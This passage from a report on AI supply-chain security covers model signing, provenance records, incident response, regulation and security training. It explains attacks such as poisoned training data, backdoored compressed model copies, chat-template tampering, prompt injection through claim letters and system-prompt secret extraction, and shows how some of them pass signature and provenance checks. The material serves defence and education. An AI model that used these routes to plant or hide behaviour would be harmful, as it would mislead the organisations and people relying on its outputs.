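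| Rewriting training text | Measured | Plausible | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Voting across slices | Plausible, but impractical | Plausible, but impractical | Ineffective if the claims are widespread | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Scanning the finished model | Measured | Measured, for topics | Ineffective | Measured | Ineffective |
| Limits on an agent's actions | Plausible | Plausible | Ineffective | Plausible | Plausible |

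## Security services for data and models

Researchers devised most of the defences described so far specifically for machine learning. Security staff can also protect datasets and model files with older tools, much as they protect payroll records. A security service is a protective function, such as checking who sent a message. The classic list comes from ISO 7498-2, a 1989 international standard that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) adopted in 1991 as Recommendation X.800, *Security architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT applications*. X.800 describes the services and the mechanisms that provide them. Lecture slides from the University of Liverpool list its five categories: authentication, access control, confidentiality, integrity and non-repudiation.

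### The five services applied to AI

Authentication means verifying that a person or system is who or what it claims to be, and access control means deciding what each may do. Confidentiality and integrity are defined earlier. Non-repudiation means keeping evidence that stops a party from later denying what it sent or received.

| Service | Dataset | Weights | Running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Confirm which contractor sent a file | Confirm which developer released the model | Confirm who is giving the agent instructions |
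| Access control | Limit who can add or relabel examples | Limit who can copy or replace the files | Limit the records, tools and addresses the agent can use |
| Confidentiality | Encrypt claims letters in storage and transit | Protect fine-tuned weights, which may reveal training text | Keep passwords and other customers' records out of its reach |
| Integrity | Check that nobody has altered the data since collection | Check the files before loading them | Protect the system prompt, saved notes and tools from changes |
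| Non-repudiation | Keep the contractor's signature on each delivery | Keep the developer's signature on each release | Log each action somewhere the agent cannot edit |

Much of the work of securing data and models is routine, though organisations often neglect it. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write access could change every model the organisation owned, so one such account, if stolen, could compromise them all.

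The list of security services fits the running agent least well. The insurer can authenticate its claims handler and record which claimant sent a letter, but the model cannot reliably distinguish the handler's words from the claimant's, so the insurer has to enforce access control outside the model.

The list also doesn't cover data that was poisoned before it was sent. It was written for messages between computers, and a message can come from the right sender, arrive unaltered and still be false. Suppose the insurer's contractor logs in with the right password and sends 5,000 labelled claims letters over an encrypted connection, with a valid signature. If a dishonest employee of the contractor has poisoned 60 of them, all five services have worked and the insurer still has poisoned data.

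### Signing a model, step by step

Signing provides authentication, integrity and some non-repudiation for files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the model-signing standard of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software.

The developer runs every file in the release through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer then writes a manifest, which lists each file's name and hash. Software can hash portions of very large files in parallel to save time.

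Next, the developer signs the manifest with a private key. A model with 13 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each is 26 gigabytes, but its manifest may be only a few kilobytes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature for the whole manifest, because separate signatures on the weights, settings and other files would be harder to check and could become inconsistent with each other.

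Developers can sign with their existing keys and certificates or with Sigstore, a free service. Sigstore lets the signer log in with an ordinary account and issues a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes, so the signer has no long-lived key to protect. It also records the signature in a public log.

The developer publishes the signature in a separate file beside the model, leaving the model's own files unchanged. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the user trusts the signer, that the signature matches the manifest, and that the hashes of the files on disk match those in the manifest. If any check fails, it should refuse to load the model. CoSAI advises checking straight after download and, ideally, again just before loading, since an intruder could change the files in between.

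Users have to know whose signature to expect. The attackers who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face could have signed their repository under their own account, and the signature would have been valid. A signature check would have exposed them only if the user had set the software to accept no signature but OpenAI's. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives the account name or certificate details that users should see when they check the signatures on Granite models.

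### How widely developers use signing

In 2023, only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%) contained signed commits. Commit signing is an older method in which people sign each change to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders could not readily check these signatures.

OpenSSF released the first version of its model-signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has used the same method to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM also signs its Granite models, but still calls signing experimental and warns that updates may break it.

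In OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said the group had been working with the model hub Kaggle to sign models on upload and check them on Kaggle's servers. Automatic checks in PyTorch and similar libraries were still a hope. They are probably the most important missing feature, because most people will not run a separate check. None of these organisations reports what share of public models is signed or how many users verify the signatures.

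### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the training data were clean. If a developer had unknowingly trained a model like Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents on poisoned web pages and signed it, every signature check would succeed, because the poisoned model is the one the developer meant to release. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee robustness, which depends on the training process and data.

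*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers often sign only the weights, leaving templates and settings open to change. An attacker could then alter a chat template, as in the GGUF campaign described earlier, without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature at the time of use would detect such a change. But it would not have stopped the GGUF attackers, who published the models themselves and could have signed each new version.

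Many users also run a different file from the one the developer signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, which mostly hold compressed copies of models. The person who compresses a model is usually not its developer, and can plant a backdoor in the compressed copy and still give it a valid signature.

A user could catch this by compressing the original model again and comparing hashes, but two honest attempts can produce different files. Some compilers round once when multiplying and adding while others round twice, and the tiny differences change the compressed weights. None of the 198 repositories that contained a model file recorded its build conditions.

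The zero is partly due to the strict test, since the GGUF format has no place to record those conditions. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight compressed files after supplying the missing compiler setting and, where necessary, the precision used for each block of weights. Turning off single rounding made almost no difference to quality, so publishers could easily fix much of this. Reproducing a file doesn't help against Egashira and colleagues' attack, because in that attack, honest compression produces the malicious version.

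Signatures also protect only stored files. GPUBreach's changes to a program in a graphics card's memory happen after the model has passed its checks.

### Provenance records and bills of materials

A provenance record documents how a model was made. In CoSAI's scheme, someone with a known identity signs a statement that a given process produced the model from given inputs. For the insurer's assistant, this would mean a chain of records covering the base model, the contractor's letters, the fine-tuning run and any compression.

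The AI supply chain is weakest at training. Software engineers can often rebuild a program from its source code and check that they get the same file, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no outsider can do this for a trained model. Users have to trust whoever recorded the training run, and an intruder who controls the training environment can produce valid records for a poisoned model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that there is not yet an efficient way to tie a model cryptographically to its training data.

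*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept platform that runs the training itself, records hashes of the dataset and model, and signs the result. Customers cannot run their own code during training because they could use it to falsify the record, but this restriction also rules out a lot of legitimate work.

A record can also be accurate and still describe poisoned data. It might correctly identify the Common Crawl collection a developer used, and give the right hash, even though that collection contains planted comments. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) acknowledges that finding subtle backdoors may require tests designed for the model's task.

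An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable record of what makes up a system, including its models, datasets, licences and known limitations. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a free tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39% of the bills of materials named a dataset. Nearly all included a description, but just 211 of those descriptions contained more than filler.

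These scores measure how much information the tool could extract from each model's page, so they may understate what some publishers disclose. Even a dataset's name is of limited use if the contents can change between downloads, as with LAION-400M. A useful bill of materials would record the hash of the copy the developer used.

That information lets investigators work quickly after an attack. If someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, a developer can search its records for every model trained on that dataset. Maruseac describes software that would do this automatically, and Google (2025) expects signed records to automate much of incident response. The hashes must exist beforehand, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them once the data have changed.

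### Testing, monitoring and reporting

Organisations often buy in services that need specialist skills or an outsider's view, such as adversarial testing, or red teaming. Testers should attack the whole AI assistant, with its documents and permissions in place, because a model that answers safely on its own may still behave unsafely when the assistant reads a letter containing malicious instructions.

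If a tester tries 300 independent attacks and all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Testing is also poor at finding backdoors, so the insurer can supplement it with a scan of the model's weights, though such scans have the limits described earlier.

Useful logs for monitoring a system in use include the retrieved documents, the commands the agent tried to issue and the version of the model that produced each answer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies suggested in May 2025 that slow changes in a model's behaviour usually indicate drift in its input data, while sudden ones point to an attack. This distinction may help detect crude attacks, but not backdoors, which leave ordinary behaviour unchanged.

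A company also needs a way for outsiders to report problems. IBM and the security company HackerOne run a bug bounty that pays people for finding flaws in IBM's Granite models. Reports about a model need more detail than reports about ordinary software, because a model's faults may appear only sometimes. A good report gives the exact model version, the full input, the settings and the number of attempts.

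### Withdrawing and rebuilding a model

When someone reports that the insurer's assistant has approved claims it should have refused, the response team's first job is to limit the damage. The team can revoke the assistant's permission to pay claims, return that work to staff, and save the logs, documents and model files before anyone changes them.

The team then has to find out which part of the system is at fault. It can repeat the failing request without the retrieved documents, then without the saved notes, and then with the base model in place of the fine-tuned one. If the bad behaviour appears in only 2% of attempts, the team needs about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Even a base model that behaves well may contain a planted behaviour, since Hu and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning could bring one out.

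If the fault is in the weights, the insurer has to withdraw the whole model, because nobody can roll weights back to a clean state (*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, 2026).

The signature on a withdrawn model still verifies, so the insurer needs its own list of blocked hashes, and its software has to check that list before loading anything. The insurer must also trace adapters and compressed copies made from the withdrawn model. A developer of an open-weight model can remove it from a hub and publish a warning, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

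If the contractor's letters caused the problem, the insurer can fine-tune the same base model again without them. This works only if it has kept the base model and the training settings, and has stored each delivery of letters separately. If the base model caused the problem, the insurer has to choose another one and repeat the fine-tuning and testing. In both cases it should clear saved notes, replace any passwords the assistant could read, and watch the new version closely before restoring its permissions.

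### Guidance, standards and law

Most of the official texts are advice.

| Text | Status | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI data security | Published May 2025 | No |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Published January 2025 | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, early 2026 | Only if a contract or law requires it |
| NIST's AI and cyber-security guidance | Several texts, some first issued as drafts | Not on private firms |
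| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | In force, with application dates postponed in 2026 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The joint guidance from agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK is the most specific about data. The agencies recommend hashing and encrypting datasets, limiting access, and recording every change in a signed log that nobody can rewrite. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision. Buyers of data or models should consider requiring suppliers to certify that their systems are free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, an honest supplier could sign it for a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

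The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that this does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger. The agencies advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data to avoid it for now. A bank training a small classifier could follow that advice, but a developer of large language models has few alternatives to the web.

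The UK code, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Under the code, developers who use public data should record where and when they collected each item, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data. They should also publish hashes of the model components they share. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European Standard. Following the standard does not by itself establish compliance with the AI Act, whose supporting standards come mainly from two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

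NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, defines the attacks, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) gives organisations a general process for managing AI risks. In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It has also begun adapting its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems to cover AI. Private firms don't have to follow these documents unless a customer or regulator requires it.

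The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts that directly creates legal duties for private firms. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training data, including its origin, and to make it as complete and free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires them, where appropriate, to have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

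These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Annex III includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals, but a claims assistant does not obviously fall under it, so many companies in the insurer's position may have no duty under either article.

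### One firm, eight attacks

The insurer downloads a signed base model, fine-tunes it on the contractor's 5,000 letters and connects the model to its documents. Suppose the insurer uses all the services described above.

| Attack | What would probably catch it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the base model's files on the hub | Signature check | The insurer must know the developer's identity |
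| A lookalike repository carries its own valid signature | Identity check | Staff may accept an unfamiliar signer |
| A model file runs code when it loads | A rule against pickle files | Scripts that come with the model |
| Somebody publishes a backdoored compressed copy | Compressing the original model in-house | The original may itself become malicious when compressed |
| An intruder alters the letters after delivery | Access control and hash comparison | An administrator may be able to change both files and hashes |
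| The contractor's employee poisons letters before delivery | Possibly a manual review | Poisoned letters with correct labels |
| A claimant hides instructions in a letter | Limits on the assistant's actions | A misleading summary needs no special permission |
| An outsider plants text on the web before the developer collects it | Nothing reliably | See below |

If the contractor's employee poisons 60 of the 5,000 letters, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 30% chance of missing them all, and needs to read about 250 to cut that to 5%. These figures assume the reviewer can recognise a poisoned letter. If the reviewer misses one and it is discovered later, the contractor's signature shows which delivery it came from.

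The last attack passes every check. A dishonest repair company could publish hundreds of dull technical pages, which a developer then collects with the rest of the web to train a model. The model could learn to omit signs of inflated costs when it summarises claims that mention the company. No published experiment has produced exactly this behaviour, but Hu and colleagues planted a more dramatic one in much the same way.

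The developer signs the model it meant to release, and the model's provenance record correctly names the web collection. The insurer's letters are clean, so its own records are accurate too. The red-team testers happen not to submit a claim involving that company. When such a claim arrives, the assistant is authorized to read it and is expected to summarize it, so the access controls and monitoring software find no violation to block.

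An ordinary audit of payments might eventually show that claims involving one repair company cost more than similar claims involving others. The insurer could then remove the company's name from a few old claims, run the original and edited versions through the assistant, and compare the summaries. If the summaries omitted the inflated costs only when the company was named, the insurer could report this specific problem to the developer, who could search its collection records for the pages responsible.

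## Skills and security education

Catching the repair company in the last example would take skilled people as well as tools. Surveys and interviews since 2020 suggest that few organisations have staff with these skills. Researchers know much less about whether teaching reduces the shortage.

### Who needs to know what

At the insurer, data scientists and engineers choose the assistant's base model, prepare the contractor's letters and run the fine-tuning. The security team protects the computers and accounts, and leads the response when something goes wrong. Managers decide which system to buy and what it may do without approval, and claims handlers rely on the assistant's summaries every day.

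| Group | What they should be able to do | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model builders | Record where training data came from, load model files without running hidden code, test for planted behaviour, rebuild a model from clean data | Taking a good benchmark score as evidence that nobody has tampered with the model |
| Security staff | Limit an agent's permissions, log its actions, trace a fault to the documents, the saved notes or the weights | Assuming that a well-known library or cloud service already prevents these attacks |
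| Managers and users | Ask suppliers for evidence, name someone responsible for the model, limit what it may do, report answers that don't match the documents | Trusting an answer because it reads well |

Nobody needs all of this knowledge. A claims handler, for example, does not have to understand spectral signatures. But the groups need enough shared vocabulary to pass problems on to each other. If a handler reports that the assistant keeps leaving out repair costs, and the security team closes the report because it finds no intruder, the data scientists will never hear about it.

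The machine learning practitioners whom Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* lacked that vocabulary, and often confused attacks on models with threats unrelated to machine learning. They also thought about the security of whole workflows, while most academic research is about single models. Thinking about the whole workflow is probably more useful for someone defending the insurer's assistant, because an attacker can get in through the letters, the notes or the chat template as well as the weights.

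### What practitioners knew between 2020 and 2023

The earliest widely cited evidence comes from Microsoft. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, and at each one they spoke to a developer who built models and to the person responsible for security. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important. Only five had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its own results.)

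When the interviewers asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning, more than any other attack. The researchers thought they might have chosen it because of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users had corrupted four years earlier. One security analyst instead named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threat, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts expected popular machine-learning libraries to be secure against such attacks already, because large companies had released them.

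These organisations had fairly mature machine-learning projects, and 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so the average company in 2020 probably knew less than they did.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% knowledge of security, and 28.7% knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Only 17.3% reported all three. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and several people declined because they felt they knew too little, so the sample probably over-represents well-informed practitioners.

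People also judge their own knowledge poorly. As a check, the questionnaire included a made-up attack in which training data deletes the model. On average, respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

The same survey gives a rare count of incidents. About one respondent in six had seen somebody get around an AI system, but most of the descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems. Only five described an attack on machine learning, and two of those were poisoning. In one of the two, employees of a partner company who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the work. The insurer's example of a dishonest contractor therefore has at least one reported parallel, and what these employees did required no technical skill.

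*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of why defences were missing. The researchers interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, hired through an advertisement on a freelancing site that did not mention security. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put any defence in place.

Interviewees learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which rarely included attacks on AI systems. Several had taken company security courses, which covered passwords and phishing. None of them monitored their models for attacks. Lack of knowledge was only part of the reason. Responsibility for defending a model was often unclear, and the security and machine-learning teams rarely talked to each other. People who wanted to protect their models could not find software ready for everyday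 use. A course would do little for these engineers unless their employers also made someone responsible for defending the models.

Freelancers may be less well informed than permanent staff at large companies. Mink and colleagues were looking for reasons, and their 21 interviews give some evidence of those, but they cannot show how common any of this is.

In *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, a paper from SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics and security of AI and big data, Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) described concern about poisoning among companies, policy-makers and users as "quite low". They cited no survey. They found the low concern unsurprising because industry and society have usually been slow to fix security weaknesses until a serious incident or a convincing demonstration. SHERPA's overview, *Security Issues, Dangers and Implications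 of Smart Information Systems (SIS)*, adds that some people equate machine intelligence with human intelligence, and that people use flawed public services without knowing they are flawed. Managers who buy such systems can make the same mistakes.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

This has changed since, though the newer surveys mostly ask about AI in general. The largest is ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), an online survey of 16,029 people responsible for cyber security, conducted in July and August 2025. They named AI as their teams' most pressing skills need (41%), ahead of cloud security (36%).

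The 41% covers both using AI for security work, such as sorting through network alerts, and protecting AI systems from attack. Learning the first teaches little about the second. ISC2 also asked which AI skills security staff need. Using AI to detect threats came first, at 42%, and using it to model threats and assess risks got 39%. Defending AI models from attack got 35%, and protecting the integrity and privacy of data in AI systems got 30%. Respondents therefore recognise the need to protect AI systems, but the 41% overstates how many have it in mind.

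ISC2 also found that 11% of respondents had encountered data poisoning in the past year and 9% had experienced model theft. The poisoning figure is hardly comparable with the two cases among the 139 respondents surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, who asked people to describe what had happened and then judged the descriptions. ISC2 counted people who reported a type of event. Several people can report the same event, and a security analyst cannot easily tell poisoned data from data that is merely bad. The 11% is weak evidence about the number of attacks, but it suggests that many more security staff now know the term.

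The International Information System Security Certification Consortium (ISC2) sells certificates, so it has an interest in the results of its survey. It found that 17% of respondents already had a qualification in AI and another 53% planned to get one. These figures don't show whether the holders can find a backdoor. Hiring managers were also less keen on AI skills than staff were, with 27% saying they were prioritising them, while 44% of professionals thought the skills were in high demand.

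The UK government has less reason to exaggerate. Its *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, by Ipsos and Perspective Economics, uses representative surveys of cyber security firms and of businesses, charities and public bodies in general, as well as interviews and job advertisements. It therefore covers organisations with no security specialist, which a survey of security professionals misses.

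The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* found that 44% of businesses had skills gaps in basic technical areas, and that gaps in incident management had risen from 27% in 2020 to 48% in 2024. Companies that sell training use such figures. Learning People's *49% of UK businesses have a cyber security skills gap* cites the 2025 edition to recommend a career in cyber security.

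Many firms, then, lack basic security skills, not just those specific to AI. A company that cannot respond to an ordinary break-in will not be able to withdraw and rebuild a poisoned model, and lessons on backdoors would be a poor use of its first training budget. Most UK businesses also lack a board member responsible for cyber security. According to the UK government's *Cyber Security Labour Market Survey and Sectoral Analysis 2025*, 27% had one, down from 38% in 2021. Among large businesses the figure was 66%.

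The World Economic Forum surveys a different group, senior executives and security chiefs, most of them at organisations with a security budget. Its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consulting firm Accenture, reported that 64% of respondents' organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. That is fast progress if the answers are accurate. But such a process may consist only of sending the supplier a questionnaire, and Accenture sells advice on AI security.

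### What courses and certificates cover

Universities have taught attacks on machine learning for years, mostly to postgraduates. The textbook *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar (2019) uses the poisoning of a spam filter as one of its main case studies. Courses often consist largely of reading research papers, which suits future researchers better than engineers. Three of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had encountered the subject at university. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms.

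The interviewees who knew about these attacks had mostly learned of them by chance, from podcasts, blogs and social media. None had come across the subject in an online course, although online courses were an important source of their general machine-learning knowledge. One data scientist had to read research papers three or four times to follow them. In 2023 Mink and colleagues knew of no course on these attacks on the two most popular online platforms, and no professional certificate in the subject.

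In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, introduced a certificate in AI security management, open only to people who already hold a senior security certificate. CompTIA, which certifies technicians, has since added an AI security examination called SecAI+. Both mainly serve security staff. A data scientist with no security background would not qualify for ISACA's certificate and may see no reason to take CompTIA's exam, so certificates have been least useful to the people who choose the training data.

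Governments influence security courses by describing what security jobs involve. In the United States, NIST maintains the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, which lists the tasks, knowledge and skills that security work requires. American colleges and employers use it to write courses and job descriptions. Its AI Security competency area covers protecting AI systems from cyber-attack, containing them properly where an organisation uses them, and countering malicious uses of AI. Only the first two concern the attacks in this report. A course can therefore fall under this heading while mostly teaching about malicious uses, such as phishing emails written with chatbots.

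Competitions teach security through practice. In a capture-the-flag contest, participants solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves they succeeded. Some contests let teams defend as well as attack. At the 2024 competition of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, teams wrote defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret, and other teams then tried to extract it. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, who organised the contest, reported that attackers broke every defence at least once. Participants who see their own defence broken will probably not rely on a system prompt to protect a password.

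Most security contests still cover conventional security. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 15 students, nearly all of whom had entered security contests, what they had learned from them. Nine named attacks on websites and nine named cryptography, but only one named attacks on machine learning.

### One possible syllabus

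A short course could cover the attacks in this report without teaching anyone to carry them out against a real target. The teacher would prepare the poisoned data and altered models and keep them on machines not connected to working systems. The learners would then try to find or contain the damage.

| Session | Exercise | What a learner should be able to do afterwards | Who attends |
|---|---|---|---|
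| Poisoned training data | Calculate a spam filter's verdict by hand, then repeat with ten times as much clean mail | Explain when extra clean data weakens poison and when it does not | Builders, security staff |
| Hidden behaviour | Test six small classifiers, some with a backdoor | Say which models are suspicious and how certain the verdict is | Builders |
| Model files | Check the format and signature of several releases, one of them from a lookalike account | Reject a valid signature from the wrong signer | Builders, security staff |
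| Text from strangers | Find the false passage behind an assistant's wrong answer | Separate a faulty document from a faulty model | Everyone |
| An agent's permissions | Set limits for a claims assistant and calculate the most it could lose in a day | Limit damage without knowing which attack is coming | Security staff, managers |
| Incident response | Diagnose an assistant that approves bad claims | Preserve evidence, find the faulty part, rebuild from clean copies | Builders, security staff |
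| Buying a system | Compare a supplier's assurances with the evidence behind them | Say what a signature or a clean scan does not show | Managers |

The exercises need little equipment, since a laptop can train a classifier of handwritten digits in minutes. Defence gets more time than attack because Mink and colleagues found that their interviewees had picked up more about attack than defence.

The session on hidden behaviour also works as an exam. The teacher does not say how many of the six models have a backdoor, so a learner who guesses at random has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. The clean models matter as much as the bad ones, because a learner who calls every model suspicious would stop the insurer from using any of them. The teacher should include at least one backdoor that the available tools cannot find, because an engineer who leaves the course believing that a clean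 scan proves a model safe may be worse off than before.

Some of this material will go out of date quickly. The attack that hid a malicious command in chat templates began in November 2026, so a course from the previous year is unlikely to have covered it. The principle that a signature should cover every file in a release would still have applied, though. It makes sense to teach one in-depth course on how models learn, how permissions work and how to investigate a fault, followed by short updates on new attacks. Security forums are a natural source for these updates.

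Builders and security staff should take the incident session together. The insurer's data scientists know how to rerun a request with the base model, and its security team knows how to preserve logs. In a real incident, they would have to do both within hours. Staff time is the main obstacle. In ISC2's survey, only 28% of respondents said their organisation allowed time for professional development during working hours, and 48% felt exhausted from trying to keep up with new threats and technologies.

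### Whether teaching works

A course can succeed by being enjoyable, teaching people something, changing how they act at work, or reducing the number of successful attacks. Employers care mostly about the last two, but no controlled study appears to have measured either for courses on attacks against machine learning.

Kakkad and colleagues come closest with a before-and-after study. They wrote two exercises for picoCTF, a contest site that Carnegie Mellon University runs for learners, and gave them to the same 15 students. The first showed how users' input changes a system that learns from it. In the second, students had to feed a bakery's chatbot misleading text to make it misclassify one of the bakery's products. With 15 minutes for each exercise, twelve students solved the first and none solved the second.

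Afterwards, more students disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought that contests were a good way to learn about machine learning. Slightly fewer than before strongly favoured contests for learning about security. The researchers measured opinions and did not test whether the students could recognise or prevent poisoning. They had no comparison group, and every student was a volunteer with an interest in security. 53% thought 15 minutes was enough for the exercise that nobody solved, which suggests that feedback forms are not a good way to judge a course.

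Grosse and colleagues' survey offers indirect evidence. Respondents who knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them, and their organisations tended to have more protective measures. Teaching might produce this pattern, but people might also learn about attacks by working where such measures exist, and companies that take security seriously might hire people who already know the subject.

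The best evidence on security training in general comes from phishing research, and it is discouraging. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of the University of California San Diego's health system. Some employees who fell for a message saw training material immediately, and others saw none. Trained employees failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Recently completing the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

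A 1.7-point reduction gives little protection. Suppose an untrained employee falls for a particular message 10% of the time and a trained one 8.3% of the time. If an attacker sends it to ten people, training lowers the chance that at least one falls for it from 65% to 58%. If the attacker sends it to a hundred, at least one is nearly certain to fall for it in both cases.

The material may have failed partly because people did not read it. In about three quarters of cases, they spent a minute or less on the training page. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for later messages, but they may have been more careful to begin with, so the exercise may not explain the whole difference.

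This result applies quite directly to awareness courses about AI. Like phishing training, a course on manipulated summaries would require claims handlers to spot a rare deception while busy with other work. Manipulated summaries would probably be harder to spot, because a phishing email often contains a visible clue, such as an odd address, whereas a summary that omits an inflated cost may contain none. The insurer would do better to give handlers a fixed routine, such as comparing the amounts in every twentieth summary with those in the letter.

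The trial's findings apply much less to engineers. An engineer who learns why pickle files are dangerous can ban them once, in the loading software, and does not have to stay alert afterwards. Engineers also make these decisions deliberately and can consult a checklist or a colleague. For them, the trial is mainly a warning against treating completion of a course, such as the health system's annual one, as evidence of protection. Several of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had received their only security training from the same general kind of course.

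A proper trial for engineers would need far fewer than 19,500 people. If 20% of untrained engineers find a planted fault in a test system and a course would raise this to 40%, a trial with about 80 engineers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers could assign the course at random, wait three months, and give everyone the same faulty system. A large technology company could run such a trial with its own staff. Until someone runs one, claims about the value of AI security courses rest on plausibility and on what people say about the courses.

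### Safe defaults and better tools

Some researchers would spend the money elsewhere. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that organisations can manage much of the risk through the design of the larger system and its processes, without making the model resistant to attack. The payment limit on the insurer's assistant is an example, and it works even if the claims handlers know nothing about prompt injection.

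Secure defaults are even better at reaching people who know nothing about the danger. PyTorch's restriction on pickle files protects engineers from the most common kind of malicious model file, even if they have never taken a security course. The analysts who assumed in 2020 that the big libraries were already safe were wrong, but making the libraries safe is easier than correcting every analyst.

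Kumar and colleagues describe a precedent at Microsoft. After a computer worm exploited a single faulty line of its server software in 2001, the company stopped developing new software for two months in early 2002 and had security experts work beside its developers to fix known flaws. This work led to a standard process for building software securely. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of its database server. The products also changed in many other ways between versions, so the declines may not be due to the process alone. Nor can the effects of tools and teaching be separated, since the developers learned from the experts while the process took shape.

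Even with secure defaults, somebody still has to choose and run the tools. An engineer in a hurry can switch off PyTorch's restriction if a model fails to load. People who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter model followed instructions to run a script, and no file format would have protected them. Someone has to decide whose signature a signature check should expect. For several attacks there is no default to install. The limits that work best, on what an agent may pay or delete, depend on the business rather than the software, so only the insurer can decide whether £200 is the right amount.

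Spending on each should therefore differ between the three groups. For managers and users, defaults should provide most of the protection, because the phishing trial suggests that vigilance is a poor defence. A little teaching can still help them ask suppliers better questions. For the few people who set the defaults, detailed teaching seems worth the money even without a trial to prove it, because one engineer's decision about permissions affects everyone who uses the assistant.

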